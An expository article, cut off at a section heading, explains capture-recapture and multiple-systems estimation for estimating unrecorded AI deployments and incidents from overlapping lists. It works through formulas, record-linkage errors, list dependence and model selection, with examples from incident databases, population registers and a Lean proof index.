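# Estimating how many AI deployments and incidents go unseen from overlapping lists

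## Partial lists and the two-list estimate

Nobody has a complete list of the AI systems in use or of the harm AI systems have done. A public register lists only the systems that someone entered in it, and an incident database lists only the incidents that its editors heard about and accepted. The true totals are usually larger and can't be determined from any single list. If a database doubles in size in a year, harm may have doubled, or reporting may have become more diligent while the amount of harm stayed the same.

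Capture-recapture is a statistical method for estimating the total number of cases in a population, including those that no list recorded. It uses the overlap between at least two incomplete lists, meaning the cases that appear on both. The name comes from ecology, where biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. When several organisations have compiled the records, usually as three or more lists, statisticians call the approach multiple-systems estimation. A list here is any partial record, and a case is one unit of whatever the analyst is counting, such as an AI system, a deployment, an incident, a death or a single logged action.

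Incident databases collect reports of harm or near-harm from AI, mostly from the press and from people who submit them. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents to an authority, whose files form another list, often a confidential one. Governments keep registers of AI systems, such as those their own departments use. Researchers compile catalogues of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. All of these lists have gaps, and comparing two lists is informative because their gaps differ. A press-based database will probably miss an incident that no journalist wrote about, while a regulator's file will lack incidents that fall below the legal threshold or that a company withheld.

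### From the overlap to the total

In an invented example, list A, a public database, contains 400 AI incidents that happened in one country in one year. List B, a regulator's file, contains 300 for the same country and year. 120 incidents are on both lists.

The completeness of list A is the share of all incidents that it contains. Nobody can measure this directly, because A's editors never learned of the incidents it is missing, but list B allows an estimate. List B contains 300 incidents that other people collected by other means, and 120 of these, or 40%, are also on A. Suppose that the two lists are independent, so that an incident on B is no more and no less likely than any other incident to be on A. The 300 incidents are then a fair sample for estimating A's completeness, which comes to 40%. Since A contains 400 incidents, the estimated total is 400 / 0.40, or 1,000.

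Write n1 for the number of cases on list A, n2 for the number on list B, m for the overlap and N for the unknown total. The argument sets m / n2, the share of B found on A, equal to n1 / N, the completeness of A. Solving for N gives

N = n1 × n2 / m = 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Starting from the other list gives the same total. B contains 120 of A's 400 incidents, so it is about 30% complete, and its 300 incidents imply a total of about 1,000.

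The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which estimates how many people have died in armed conflicts, derives the same formula from probabilities in its guide *Multiple Systems Estimation*. The chance that a case is on list A is n1 / N, and the chance that it is on list B is n2 / N. If the lists are independent, the chance that it is on both is the product of the two. That chance is also m / N, and setting the two expressions equal gives N = n1 × n2 / m. In the guide's example, lists of ten and eight people have two in common, so the estimated population is 40.

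In a table of the larger example, the analyst can count three of the inner cells and has to estimate the fourth, which holds the unseen cases.

| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Not on list A | 180 | 420 (estimated) | 600 (estimated) |
| Total | 300 | 700 (estimated) | 1,000 (estimated) |

The two lists contain 580 different incidents: 120 on both, 280 on A only and 180 on B only. The remaining 420 incidents in the population are on neither list, and this number is called the unseen count. Together the lists are therefore about 58% complete.

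A quicker way to get the 420 uses the odds ratio between the lists, which becomes important once independence is in doubt. Among incidents on list B, the odds of being on A are 120 to 180. Among incidents not on B, they are 280 to the unseen count. The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second. If the lists are independent, it equals 1, so the unseen count must be 280 × 180 / 120 = 420. Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2023) derive the estimate this way in *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation*. If the odds ratio is not 1, the lists are dependent. They tend to hold the same cases when it is above 1 and different cases when it is below 1.

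For two lists of fixed size, a smaller overlap implies a larger total. If the analyst had found only 60 shared incidents, the estimated total would have been 2,000. With 240 shared, it would have been 500, and only 40 incidents would have been missing from both lists. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, illustrate this with a police force and a charity that each record victims of trafficking. A large overlap suggests that the two have together met most of the victims, while a small overlap suggests that most victims remain unknown. They add that this holds only if the lists are independent. Two organisations that work in different districts would share few names even if there were few victims.

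### How far chance can move the estimate

Even if the lists are independent, the overlap varies by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, each with a 40% chance of being on A and a 30% chance of being on B. The expected overlap is 120, but in a particular year it could easily be 110 or 130.

Chance variation in the overlap makes the Lincoln-Petersen estimate too high on average, and the excess is worst when the lists are short. With lists of 400 and 300, an overlap of 110 gives an estimate of 1,091, which is 91 too high, while an overlap of 130 gives 923, which is 77 too low. Because the formula divides by the overlap, m, an overlap that is too small shifts the estimate more than one that is too large by the same amount. If the overlap is zero, the formula gives no finite estimate.

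The statistician Douglas Chapman published a correction in 1951 that amounts to adding one in the right places:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

For the example, this gives 401 × 301 / 121 − 1, or about 997. A difference of three in a thousand hardly matters here, but the difference between the formulas matters more in small populations, as Zult and colleagues showed by simulation. They set the true total at 100, gave each case a 50% chance of being on one list and a 20% chance of being on the other, and ran this 20,000 times. The Lincoln-Petersen estimates averaged 105.3 and Chapman's 100.1. With a true total of 10,000 and chances of 30% and 10%, the averages were 10,018 and 9,997, so either formula would do.

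Chapman's correction is reliable only if the overlap expected under independence, n1 × n2 / N, exceeds the natural logarithm of N. That threshold is roughly five shared cases for a population of 100, seven for 1,000 and nine for 10,000. Zult and colleagues also simulated a situation below the threshold, with a true total of 100 and two lists of about 15 cases each. Chapman's formula averaged 92 and the uncorrected one 146, even after they had replaced the most extreme results with milder ones. Neither formula gives a reliable estimate from two short lists that share only two or three cases.

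The usual measure of the remaining uncertainty is a variance. For Chapman's estimate it is

variance = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)² × (m + 2)).

*Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*, a study of crashes in Bamako, Mali, in 2012, used this formula to calculate its 95% intervals after matching the victims in two sources of records. In the running example, the variance is about 3,406 and its square root, the standard error, is about 58. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 997, from about 882 to 1,111.

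The lists already contain 580 of the incidents, so all of the uncertainty in that interval is about the rest, and the unseen count lies anywhere between about 300 and 530. An error of 11% in the total is therefore an error of 27% in the unseen count. The interval also gets much wider relative to the estimate when there are fewer records. If the lists had 40 and 30 incidents, with 12 in common, every count would be a tenth as large and the estimate would be close to 100, but the interval would run from about 65 to 129. Its lower end would be barely above the 58 incidents already on the lists.

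The "95%" refers to interval coverage. If one could draw both lists afresh many times, with the estimate's premises true each time, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the real total. The interval therefore accounts only for chance, and not for a regulator who copies cases from the public database, records that the analyst matched wrongly, or incidents that no one outside a company could ever hear about. Longer lists do not fix these problems. Lists of 4,000 and 3,000 with 1,200 in common would narrow the interval to about 4% either side of 10,000, but dependence between the lists would still bias the estimate.

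### What has to be true

Statisticians divide up the premises of the two-list estimate in slightly different ways. Zult and colleagues give four. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, gives five, because he counts separately the requirement that the lists contain no duplicates and nothing from outside the population. Put together, they come to this:

1. The population has one definition that fits both lists, and it is closed, which means that it neither gains nor loses cases during the period the lists cover.
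2. The analyst matches the records correctly, so that the overlap includes every case on both lists and no false pairs.
3. The lists are independent, so that a case's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other.
4. On at least one of the two lists, every case has the same chance of appearing.
5. No case is impossible to find.

The requirement of a closed population is easiest to meet for past events. HRDAG gives the example of people who collect reports in 2012 about deaths in 2010. New reports may arrive, but the number of people who died in 2010 can't change. AI incidents from a past year are similar, provided that everyone agrees on what an incident is. The requirement is harder to meet for AI systems in use, because an agency may retire one system and start another between the dates of two registers. A system missing from one register may therefore not have been in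 use when that register was compiled.

The estimate depends heavily on m, which comes from matching records across the two lists, a task statisticians call record linkage. Each missed pair makes the estimated total too high, and each false pair makes it too low.

Heterogeneity means that some incidents are more likely to be found than others. Some statements of the premises require equal chances on both lists, but Račinskij and Zult and colleagues both point out that equal chances on one list are enough. Suppose that 500 of the example's 1,000 incidents are conspicuous and 500 are obscure. The regulator learns of half the conspicuous ones and a tenth of the obscure ones, so list B has 250 and 50, or 300 in total. If the editors of list A find 40% of each kind, they record 200 of each, and the overlap is 40% of list B's 300, or 120. The estimate is still 1,000, which is correct, even though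 list B contains five times as many conspicuous incidents as obscure ones. The estimate goes wrong when both lists favour conspicuous incidents, which is likely if the regulator's staff and the database's staff read the same newspapers.

The last premise follows from the fourth if the equal chance is above zero, and Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, combine the two into one assumption, that the chances are equal and bounded away from zero. The last premise is still worth stating separately because its failure doesn't change the list counts. If the example also included 200 incidents inside companies that never tell anyone, lists A and B would still hold 400 and 300 cases and share 120. The analyst would still estimate 1,000, but the true total would be 1,200. The estimate covers only the cases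 that the lists' compilers had some chance of finding.

With two lists, the analyst cannot use the counts to check the model's premises, including independence. The model has three unknowns (the total and the chance of appearing on each list) and there are only three observed counts (on A only, on B only, on both), so it fits the counts perfectly whether or not the lists are independent. Independence is here what Binette and Steorts call an identifying assumption, a rule that ties the chance of being on no list to the observable patterns. Three or more lists still require a rule of this kind, though it can be weaker.

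### Where the method came from

The reasoning is much older than its statistical theory. According to Binette and Steorts, John Graunt used similar ideas to estimate the population of London in 1661. Laplace applied them to France in *Sur les naissances, les mariages et les morts*, a memoir for the Paris Academy's volume for 1783. Officials had registered an average of 973,054.5 births a year in 1781 and 1782, and counts in sample districts had found about 26 inhabitants for each annual birth, which gave a population of about 25.3 million. In the two-list estimate, the birth registers are list A, the inhabitants of the sample districts are list B, and the babies born in those districts are the overlap. Laplace also calculated that officials would need to have counted 771,469 people for the odds to be a thousand to one that the error was under half a million, and he recommended a million or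 more. For a later estimate he had a sample of 2,037,615 people with 71,866 births a year. *Introduction to the handbook* (2005), published by the US Geological Survey, works through that later calculation, gets about 28.3 million people, and notes that the method is equivalent to Lincoln-Petersen.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is named after two men who studied animals. C. G. Johannes Petersen reported in 1896 on young plaice migrating into a Danish fjord. The usual accounts credit him with the estimate, but Goudie and Goudie (2007), in *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?*, examine the claim that he never used it and trace its modern form to fisheries work in the early twentieth century. Lincoln (1930) set out to estimate the number of ducks in *Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns*, a US Department of Agriculture circular. According to *Lincoln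 estimates of mallard (Anas platyrhynchos) abundance in North America*, he reasoned that if hunters shoot a tenth of the ducks that biologists have banded, the total number shot that season is about a tenth of all ducks. Hunters don't report every band they find, so biologists have to estimate the reporting rate separately. Each unreported band is a missed match, so without this adjustment the estimate would be too high.

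Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming brought the method back to human records in 1949, using it to estimate birth and death rates and how many births and deaths the official registers had missed. A regulator would now ask a similar question about AI. Zoe Schnabel had already used more than two catches in 1938, and in 1972 Stephen Fienberg gave the general treatment for any number of lists. He used log-linear models, which describe the count in each pattern of list membership and can allow chosen lists to depend on one another. The US Census Bureau uses related methods to estimate the country's population more accurately, and epidemiologists use them to judge how complete a disease register is, as HRDAG notes.

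People have doubted the method's premises for nearly as long as they have applied it. In the 1820s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who had promoted Laplace's approach as a cheaper kind of census, gave it up after the Baron de Keverberg questioned its assumptions. In 1999 the statistician Richard Cormack, who had himself worked on the theory, wrote that many of the estimates in epidemiology were "not scientifically justified by the underlying data". Proponents of the method replied, and the exchange continued into 2000.

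## What counts as one case, and when two records match

The two-list estimate is a number of cases, so it has no clear meaning until the analyst defines a case. The unit is obvious when counting ducks or dead people, but not when counting AI systems. Suppose a company trains a model, twenty firms build products on it, and fifty public agencies use one of those products, running its agent a million times a year in total. An analyst could count one model, twenty products, fifty deployments or a million runs. The right unit depends on who will use the estimate. A safety regulator may care about the model, while a citizen who wants to know which offices use AI needs the deployments.

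The choice of unit also changes how complete a list is. Suppose a country's agencies use 100 AI products. Ten are used by 50 agencies each and the other 90 by one agency each, which makes 590 deployments. A register that lists every deployment of the ten widely used products and of 30 others covers 40% of the products but about 90% of the deployments.

Incidents are harder to separate than systems. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built mostly from press reports, has one entry for the scandal. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe the tension between treating such a case as one event and treating each family's experience as a separate incident. They also can't say exactly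 when the scandal began or ended. For Russian disinformation, the database has entries for both a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska and whole campaigns, so adding them up may count some harm twice. The editors have proposed the label "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harm and the same system as a known one. A translation system that makes the same sexist error for thousands of users would produce thousands of variants.

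*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, uses a coarse unit of counting. A malware campaign gets one record, however many victims or downloads it had. One record covers more than 30,000 downloads, and it counts the same as another for an attack that ran code on 16 people's machines.

Either convention can work, but two lists that follow different conventions can't be compared directly. If a campaign hits 40 companies and each reports it, a regulator's file has 40 records where the registry has one. An analyst who pairs records one to one will leave 39 reports unmatched and overestimate the total. Both lists need the same unit before anyone counts the overlap, usually the coarser one, because nobody can split a campaign record into victims it doesn't list.

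### Populations that change during the count

The population also has to be closed, meaning that no systems enter or leave it between the two lists, but agencies keep starting and retiring AI systems. Suppose 1,000 systems are in use in January, when list A's compilers find 400 of them. By December, agencies have retired 200 systems, including 80 of those on A, and started 200 new ones. List B's compilers then find 300 of the 1,000 systems in use. If B includes 30% of the 320 remaining systems from A, the overlap is 96 and the estimate is 400 × 300 / 96, or 1,250. That is higher than both the 1,000 systems in use at each date and the 1,200 in use at some point in the year.

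Turnover is less of a problem when it goes in only one direction and affects listed and unlisted systems alike. If agencies only retire systems, the formula still gives the January total, and if they only add systems, it gives the December total.

The choice of unit also determines whether an update creates a new case. When a vendor replaces the model behind a product, an analyst who counts products still has the same case, while one who counts combinations of product and model has lost one case and gained another. For popular products, this could happen every few months.

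Past incidents don't disappear, but editors may add them years late. The delay causes no problem if both lists date incidents by when they happened. But if one list uses the disclosure date, as the Agent Incident Registry does, the same incident can be dated 2024 on one list and 2026 on the other. An analyst who compares the lists for a single year will then miss the match.

### Entries that should no longer be there

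Even very good registers have entries for people who have left, and removing them can distort other figures. *Suomen ennakkoväkiluku oli 5 664 010 lokakuun 2026 lopussa* (2026), a release from Finland's statistics office, Tilastokeskus, gives 7,217 moves from Finland to Estonia between January and October 2026, against 1,548 in the same months of 2025. The increase came from a correction to the records. Under a new treaty, a person can have a permanent address in only one of the two countries, so in early 2026 officials recorded as emigrants people who had an address in both but lived in Estonia. Many had presumably left years before. Recorded emigration to all countries rose by 3,053, but excluding Estonia it fell by about 2,600.

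Officials found these entries by comparing the two countries' registers. According to Global Estonian's *Data travels with people*, the registers listed different official addresses for more than 13,000 people, and the exchange reduced Estonia's official population by nearly 6,000.

Sweden requires people to deregister when they leave, but many don't know this and have little reason to deregister. *Immigration, mortality, and national life expectancy in the Nordic region, 1990–2019* cites an estimate that the share of registered migrants who no longer lived in Sweden rose from 2% in 1990 to 5% in 2012. After researchers corrected for this, mortality among migrants at young adult ages was 1.2 to 1.5 times the uncorrected rate.

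Brown, Matechou and colleagues (2026), in *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size*, used traces in other registers to work out who was still in Sweden. They followed 721,854 foreign-born adults who first arrived between 2003 and 2016 through ten yearly registers, including records of earnings, studies and marriages. Their model does not require a closed population, because it assigns each person a hidden state each year (present, abroad or dead, in its simplest form) and estimates the chances of moving between states and of leaving a trace in each register.

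Some traces are false. A person who has gone abroad still appears in the family income register if someone else in the household has an income. Among people with no other trace that year, about 70% of women and 61% of men were probably in Sweden. By the third such year in a row, the probability of being in Sweden was close to zero for both. In a test on 5% of the data, ignoring false traces lowered the estimated number of out-of-date entries by about 3–4%.

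An AI register could use similar evidence that a system is still in use, such as log-ins or recent decisions. A licence that renews automatically would be as misleading as family income. But Brown and colleagues had ten registers and fourteen years of data, all linked by a personal identification number. AI systems have no identification number that all registers use.

With less data, an analyst might use a statistical model to identify the dead entries. A latent class model, for example, sorts records into hidden groups according to which registers they tend to appear in. *On estimating the size of overcoverage with the latent class model* (2020) argues that such a group is hard to interpret. If its members have a 20–29% chance of appearing in each of four registers, they may be people who have left the country, whose records the analyst should delete, or residents who are hard to find,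 whom the analyst most wants to count.

Outside evidence is a better remedy. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) recommends combining audits with signs of life. Duplicates are easier to detect because both records lead to the same person. An entry that corresponds to nobody is harder to identify because it fails to match, as does the record of a real person whom the other list missed.

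### How errors move the total

The table applies several errors to the earlier example, in which list A has 400 incidents, list B has 300 and the true total is 1,000. The lists are independent apart from the errors.

| Error | List A | List B | Overlap | Estimated total | Estimated unseen count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 300 | 120 | 1,000 | 420 |
| Analyst misses 24 true matches | 400 | 300 | 96 | 1,250 | 646 |
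| Analyst adds 24 false matches | 400 | 300 | 144 | 833 | 277 |
| 60 of B's records are not real cases | 400 | 300 | 96 | 1,250 | 646 |
| Both lists also have the same 100 dead entries | 500 | 400 | 220 | 909 | 229 |

If the analyst misses 24 of the 120 true matches, the estimated total rises by 25% and the unseen count by 54%. If the analyst instead adds 24 false matches to the 120 true ones, the total falls by 17% and the unseen count by 34%. The two kinds of error can cancel out, but only by chance.

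The fourth row covers records that don't belong on the list, such as a hoax or an incident that involved no AI. Of B's 300 records, 240 are real cases. A includes 40% of those, or 96, and the other 60 records in B can't match anything. A list's precision is the share of its records that are real cases in the population, so B's precision is 240 / 300, or 0.8. The estimate is too high by a factor of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If A also had a precision of 0.8 and its false records never matched either, the two factors would multiply and the estimate would be 1.56 times the true number.

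Missed matches, false records and the turnover of systems between January and December all produce the same counts here. An analyst who sees 400, 300 and 96 can't tell which of these happened, or whether the lists are sound and there really are 1,250 cases.

Entries for retired systems can also lower the estimate. If both registers still list the same 100 retired systems, these all match, and the estimate falls to 909 even though the lists have grown. So an out-of-date register doesn't necessarily give an upper limit.

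Matching errors may also affect some kinds of cases more than others. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), a simulation study of Germany's planned register-based census of 2031, predicts that linkage errors will affect parts of the population differently, so a single correction wouldn't work for all of them. Records of AI systems may well have the same problem, since a product is harder to match if its vendor has renamed it or agencies use in-house names for it. Matching also fails in the logs of AI agents.

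An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the overlap by multiplying it by the share of links that are correct and dividing by the share of true matches that the procedure finds. If all 96 links are correct and the procedure finds 80% of true matches, the real overlap is 96 / 0.8, or 120. In real data nobody knows the share of false links, but *FlexRL* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, can estimate it from the linkage model's own scores or from synthetic records. If an analyst knows only that the procedure finds between 70% and 90% of true matches, the corrected total could be anywhere from 875 to 1,125. This uncertainty is in addition to the 95% interval for chance in the original example, which is about as wide.

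### A machine-written proof with a complete list

Analysts can rarely check an estimate against the true answer, but a large computer-checked proof gave them a chance to. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the AI model Claude. It contains about 175,000 files of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. Volunteers who began to prune it needed to know which declarations (named definitions and theorems) the rest of the proof used.

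A text search for uses of eight declarations within their own files missed matches because it skipped names that came after a dot. It found no uses, so one change deleted all eight. Six were in use, and the proof no longer compiled. A second change restored those six three minutes later.

The definition of a use made an even bigger difference. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, built an index from the compiled files and found 454,574 declarations that no other file used. Only 16,029 of these had no recorded use anywhere, and nearly all the rest were used within their own files.

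They then tried capture-recapture on 1,000 randomly chosen files. They counted each pair of a file and a declaration it uses as one case, however often the file uses that declaration. The compiled index gave 74,660 pairs in which the declaration came from another file, and they used these as both the full truth and the first list. The second list came from a program that searched the text for names. A simple version of the program proposed 14,704 pairs, of which 12,025 were real, a precision of 81.8%. The two-list estimate was therefore 74,660 × 14,704 / 12,025, or about 91,300, which is 1.22 times the true number. A more careful version had a precision of 87.4% and gave an estimate 1.14 times the true number.

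Those two ratios follow from algebra alone. Write C for the number of pairs on the complete list, T for the number that the text search proposes and M for the number on both. The estimate is C × T / M, and dividing it by the true count, C, gives T / M. Precision is M / T, so the ratio is always 1 / precision. The share of real pairs that the search finds, only 16% for the simple version and 45% for the careful one, cancels out. Takamatsu and colleagues point all this out, and they checked the identity with a formal proof in Lean.

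The study measured the precision of a plausible text search and found that nearly one in five of the simple version's pairs was false, mostly because different declarations share parts of their names. These were false records on one list, so they raised the estimate, whereas false links between two lists would have lowered it. Ecologists have a similar problem when they identify animals from genetic samples, because an error in reading the genes creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again.

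The usual 95% interval for the simple version would have run from 90,654 to 91,930, far above the true 74,660. The interval was narrow because thousands of shared pairs left very little chance variation, and it doesn't account for false records. One of the study's lists was complete by design, so the study can't show how the method performs when both lists have gaps, as they would for AI incidents.

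### Merging reports in the Agent Incident Registry

AI incidents have no compiled index, and people have to decide which reports describe the same event. Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates by searching 17 source channels, including incident databases, security advisories, companies' own disclosures, and press and legal records. They looked for links between candidates using exact identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the same vendor and date, and similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed link, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

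Their rules merge all reports of the same event. The discovery of a vulnerability and a later campaign that exploits it become separate records only if the campaign has its own source and whether it caused anyone real harm must be assessed separately. Each record in the catalogue needs a source that the team could retrieve and a quotation that supports the record. At the time of publication, 52 leads had not met this requirement and were left out of the statistics. The requirement should improve the list's precision but exclude some real events.

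The curator's review protects against false links better than against missed ones, because the curator would never have compared two reports that none of the criteria connected. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the team doesn't report how often two people working separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues also point out that the 115 duplicates don't measure how many events nobody disclosed.

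The registry includes a record of every merge decision. If another database has separate records for a vulnerability and its exploitation, but the registry has only one, an analyst can return to the original candidates and split them the same way before counting the overlap.

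## When the lists depend on one another

The two-list estimate can be far off even if both lists use the same definition and the analyst matches every record correctly. In the running example, 120 of the regulator's 300 incidents are also in the public database. If the regulator's staff learned of some of those 120 by reading the database, the overlap is larger than two separate searches would have produced, and the estimate of 1,000 is too low.

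The size of the error depends on the odds ratio between the lists, which is 1 if they are independent:

odds ratio = (both × unseen) / (A only × B only).

Solving for the unseen count gives

unseen = odds ratio × (A only × B only) / both.

In the example, this is 420 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Unseen count | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 | 790 |
| 1 | 420 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 840 | 1,420 |
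| 3 | 1,260 | 1,840 |

The 95% interval for chance ran from about 882 to 1,111, so an odds ratio of 0.5 or 2 would put the true total outside it. All four rows have the same three observed counts, so the analyst has to learn about the odds ratio from how the compilers worked or from a third list.

### How lists come to depend on each other

The most direct cause of dependence between lists is that one is a source of cases for another. A regulator may open a file after reading about an incident in a public database, or the database's editors may copy an incident from a regulator's published report. Either practice raises the odds ratio between the two lists above 1.

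Two lists can also draw on the same source even if their compilers have no contact. In 2015 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics used a database of arrest-related deaths and the FBI's homicide reports to estimate how many people the police had killed. HRDAG's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* points out that four states found their cases for the database in a national reporting system for violent deaths. If the FBI's list drew on that system too, a death recorded there would probably appear on both lists.

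Other practices push the odds ratio below 1. Editors may leave out incidents that a regulator has already published, to avoid duplicating work. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) gives the examples of groups that cover different regions and groups that collect testimony from supporters of rival parties. Appearing on one list can also prevent a case from appearing on any other afterwards. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data* (Schaller, Titman and McCrea, 2026) calls such a list "absorbing". Death certificates are an example, because a patient who dies in March can't enter a clinic's records in June.

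*Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (2025) adds that lists can depend on one another even when their compilers have no contact and share no source, because some cases are easier for everyone to find. The next section covers this cause.

An analyst can partly check whether lists depend on one another by reading how they were made. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) did this in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* for two sets of interviews about killings in the Kosovo war, one by the American Bar Association and one by Human Rights Watch. The project's documentation reported no overt effort to exclude or include witnesses who had already spoken to another group, and the interviews covered similar areas. The three researchers concluded that independence was plausible for this pair, though Human Rights Watch had chosen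 regions partly from refugees' reports, which might have led it to cases that others also knew about.

Pairs of lists of killings usually show positive dependence. Lum and Ball estimated odds ratios for pairs of lists from five countries with at least three lists each. The ratio was above 1, indicating positive dependence, for 68% of pairs in Syria, 76% in Sierra Leone, 85% in Colombia, 87% in Guatemala and 93% in Kosovo.

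They then applied those odds ratios to the American police killings. Of the 5,324 deaths recorded, 1,681 were on both lists, 1,939 were on one list only and 1,704 were on the other only. Assuming independence, the Bureau had estimated a total of 7,427. With odds ratios like those in the five countries, the total rose to around 10,000, and the share of killings on neither list rose from 28% to 47%. A total of 10,000 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4. The correction depends on American records resembling lists from countries at war, which is debatable. The Colombian data, however, included a police list and a list from media and non-governmental reports. The upward direction of the correction seems more reliable than its size, since 26 states had relied solely on the media to find cases for the first list.

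### What a third list adds

Suppose researchers compile a third list of AI incidents, C. In a new example, the three lists contain 550 different incidents.

| Lists the incident is on | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40 |
| A and B only | 60 |
| A and C only | 50 |
| B and C only | 30 |
| A only | 150 |
| B only | 120 |
| C only | 100 |
| None | unknown |

List C includes some incidents that both A and B missed. Among the 220 incidents on C, 40 are on both A and B, 50 on A but not B, 30 on B but not A, and 100 on neither. The odds ratio between A and B is therefore (40 × 100) / (50 × 30), or about 2.67, which means that A and B tend to include the same incidents, at least among those on C.

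Among incidents that are not on C, the odds ratio between A and B is (60 × unseen) / (150 × 120), which includes the unknown count. If this odds ratio is also 2.67, the unseen count is 2.67 × 150 × 120 / 60, or 800. In one formula,

unseen = (40 × 150 × 120 × 100) / (60 × 50 × 30) = 800,

and the estimated total is 550 + 800, or 1,350.

Statisticians usually write this as a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of each expected count is a sum of terms:

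log(expected count) = u + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc.

The term a applies only to incidents on A, ab only to incidents on both A and B, and so on. The terms for pairs are called pairwise interactions, and ab is the log odds ratio between A and B when membership of C is held fixed. If all three pairwise interactions are zero, the lists are independent. Only the term u applies to incidents on no list, so the estimated unseen count is e to the power u.

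A complete model would also have a three-way interaction, abc, but it would then have eight terms, and there are only seven counts to estimate them from. The usual solution is to set abc to zero, which assumes that the odds ratio between A and B is the same for incidents on C as for incidents not on C. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues note that the equivalent assumption for four lists concerns ratios of odds ratios, which hardly anyone can judge from what they know about the lists. Richard Cormack called the general assumption an "act of faith". A later section covers what happens when it is wrong.

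Comparing the lists two at a time would not have revealed the problem. The two-list formula gives 750 for A and B, 733 for A and C, and 786 for B and C. Agreement among these estimates doesn't show that the lists are independent, because if all three pairs are positively dependent to a similar degree, all three estimates are too low.

Allowing for dependence makes the estimate much less precise. The 95% interval for the unseen count runs from about 406 to 1,577. The estimate is most sensitive to the smallest counts. A few matching errors could change the number of incidents on B and C only from 30 to 24, which would raise the estimate to 1,000, or to 36, which would lower it to 667.

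### Choosing which lists may depend on each other

The model with all three pairwise interactions fits the seven counts perfectly because it has seven terms. An analyst who suspects that some of the interactions only reflect chance may leave them out. Keeping or dropping each of the three interactions gives eight possible models.

| Pairs allowed to depend | Unseen count | Total | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
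| None | 247 | 797 | 21.6 | 38.8 |
| AB | 275 | 825 | 22.3 | 43.8 |
| AC | 277 | 827 | 21.6 | 43.2 |
| BC | 250 | 800 | 23.5 | 45.1 |
| AB and AC | 400 | 950 | 19.0 | 44.8 |
| AB and BC | 300 | 850 | 23.8 | 49.6 |
| AC and BC | 300 | 850 | 23.1 | 49.0 |
| All three | 800 | 1,350 | 14.0 | 44.2 |

The last two columns show two scores for comparing models, omitting a constant shared by every row. Each score adds a penalty for every term in the model to a measure of how badly the model fits, and analysts choose the model with the lowest score. The penalty per term is 2 points for Akaike's information criterion (AIC). For the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), it is the natural logarithm of the number of observed cases, which is 6.3 points here.

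Adding all three interactions to the independence model improves the fit by 13.6 points. The penalty for adding them is 6 points under AIC and 19 under BIC, so an analyst who uses AIC keeps them and reports 1,350, while one who uses BIC drops them and reports 797. Both criteria measure how well a model describes the incidents on the lists, so they can't be used to check its prediction for the missing incidents.

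Stephen Fienberg recommended using as few terms as possible, because each extra term makes the estimate more variable. He also warned that too few terms could bias the estimate so badly that its stated variance would mean nothing. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues think the bias is the greater danger. They argue that analysts who assume the highest-order interaction is zero should keep all the others, because each further omission is another assumption that could be false.

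Choosing a model gets harder with more lists. Five lists allow 6,893 models (Silverman, Chan and Vincent, 2023, *Bootstrapping Multiple Systems Estimates to Account for Model Selection*). Analysts often pick one and calculate the interval as though that model were certain to be right, which makes the interval too narrow. A bootstrap can correct this by drawing many new data sets at random from the observed cases, choosing a model afresh for each one, and using the spread of the resulting totals. To save time, Silverman and colleagues considered only the models that scored best on the original data, for instance the top 50, and found that this restriction had little effect on the intervals.

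Another approach is to average over many models, giving more weight to those that the data support. HRDAG (2015) released software for a Bayesian version of this, partly to deal with uncertainty about which lists depend on each other. It handles up to five lists, and with five it averages 822 models.

Averaging can still give unstable results, as Silverman (2019) found in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, using lists of 8,234 trafficking victims in the Netherlands. When he capped the unseen count at ten times the number of known victims, the 95% interval for the total was 40,800 to 55,400. When he allowed totals of up to 250,000, a second cluster of much larger totals appeared, with a probability of about 34%, and the upper end of the interval rose to 202,800. The median only moved from 47,900 to 50,300, so reporting only the median would have hidden the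 second cluster.

### Empty overlaps and pooled lists

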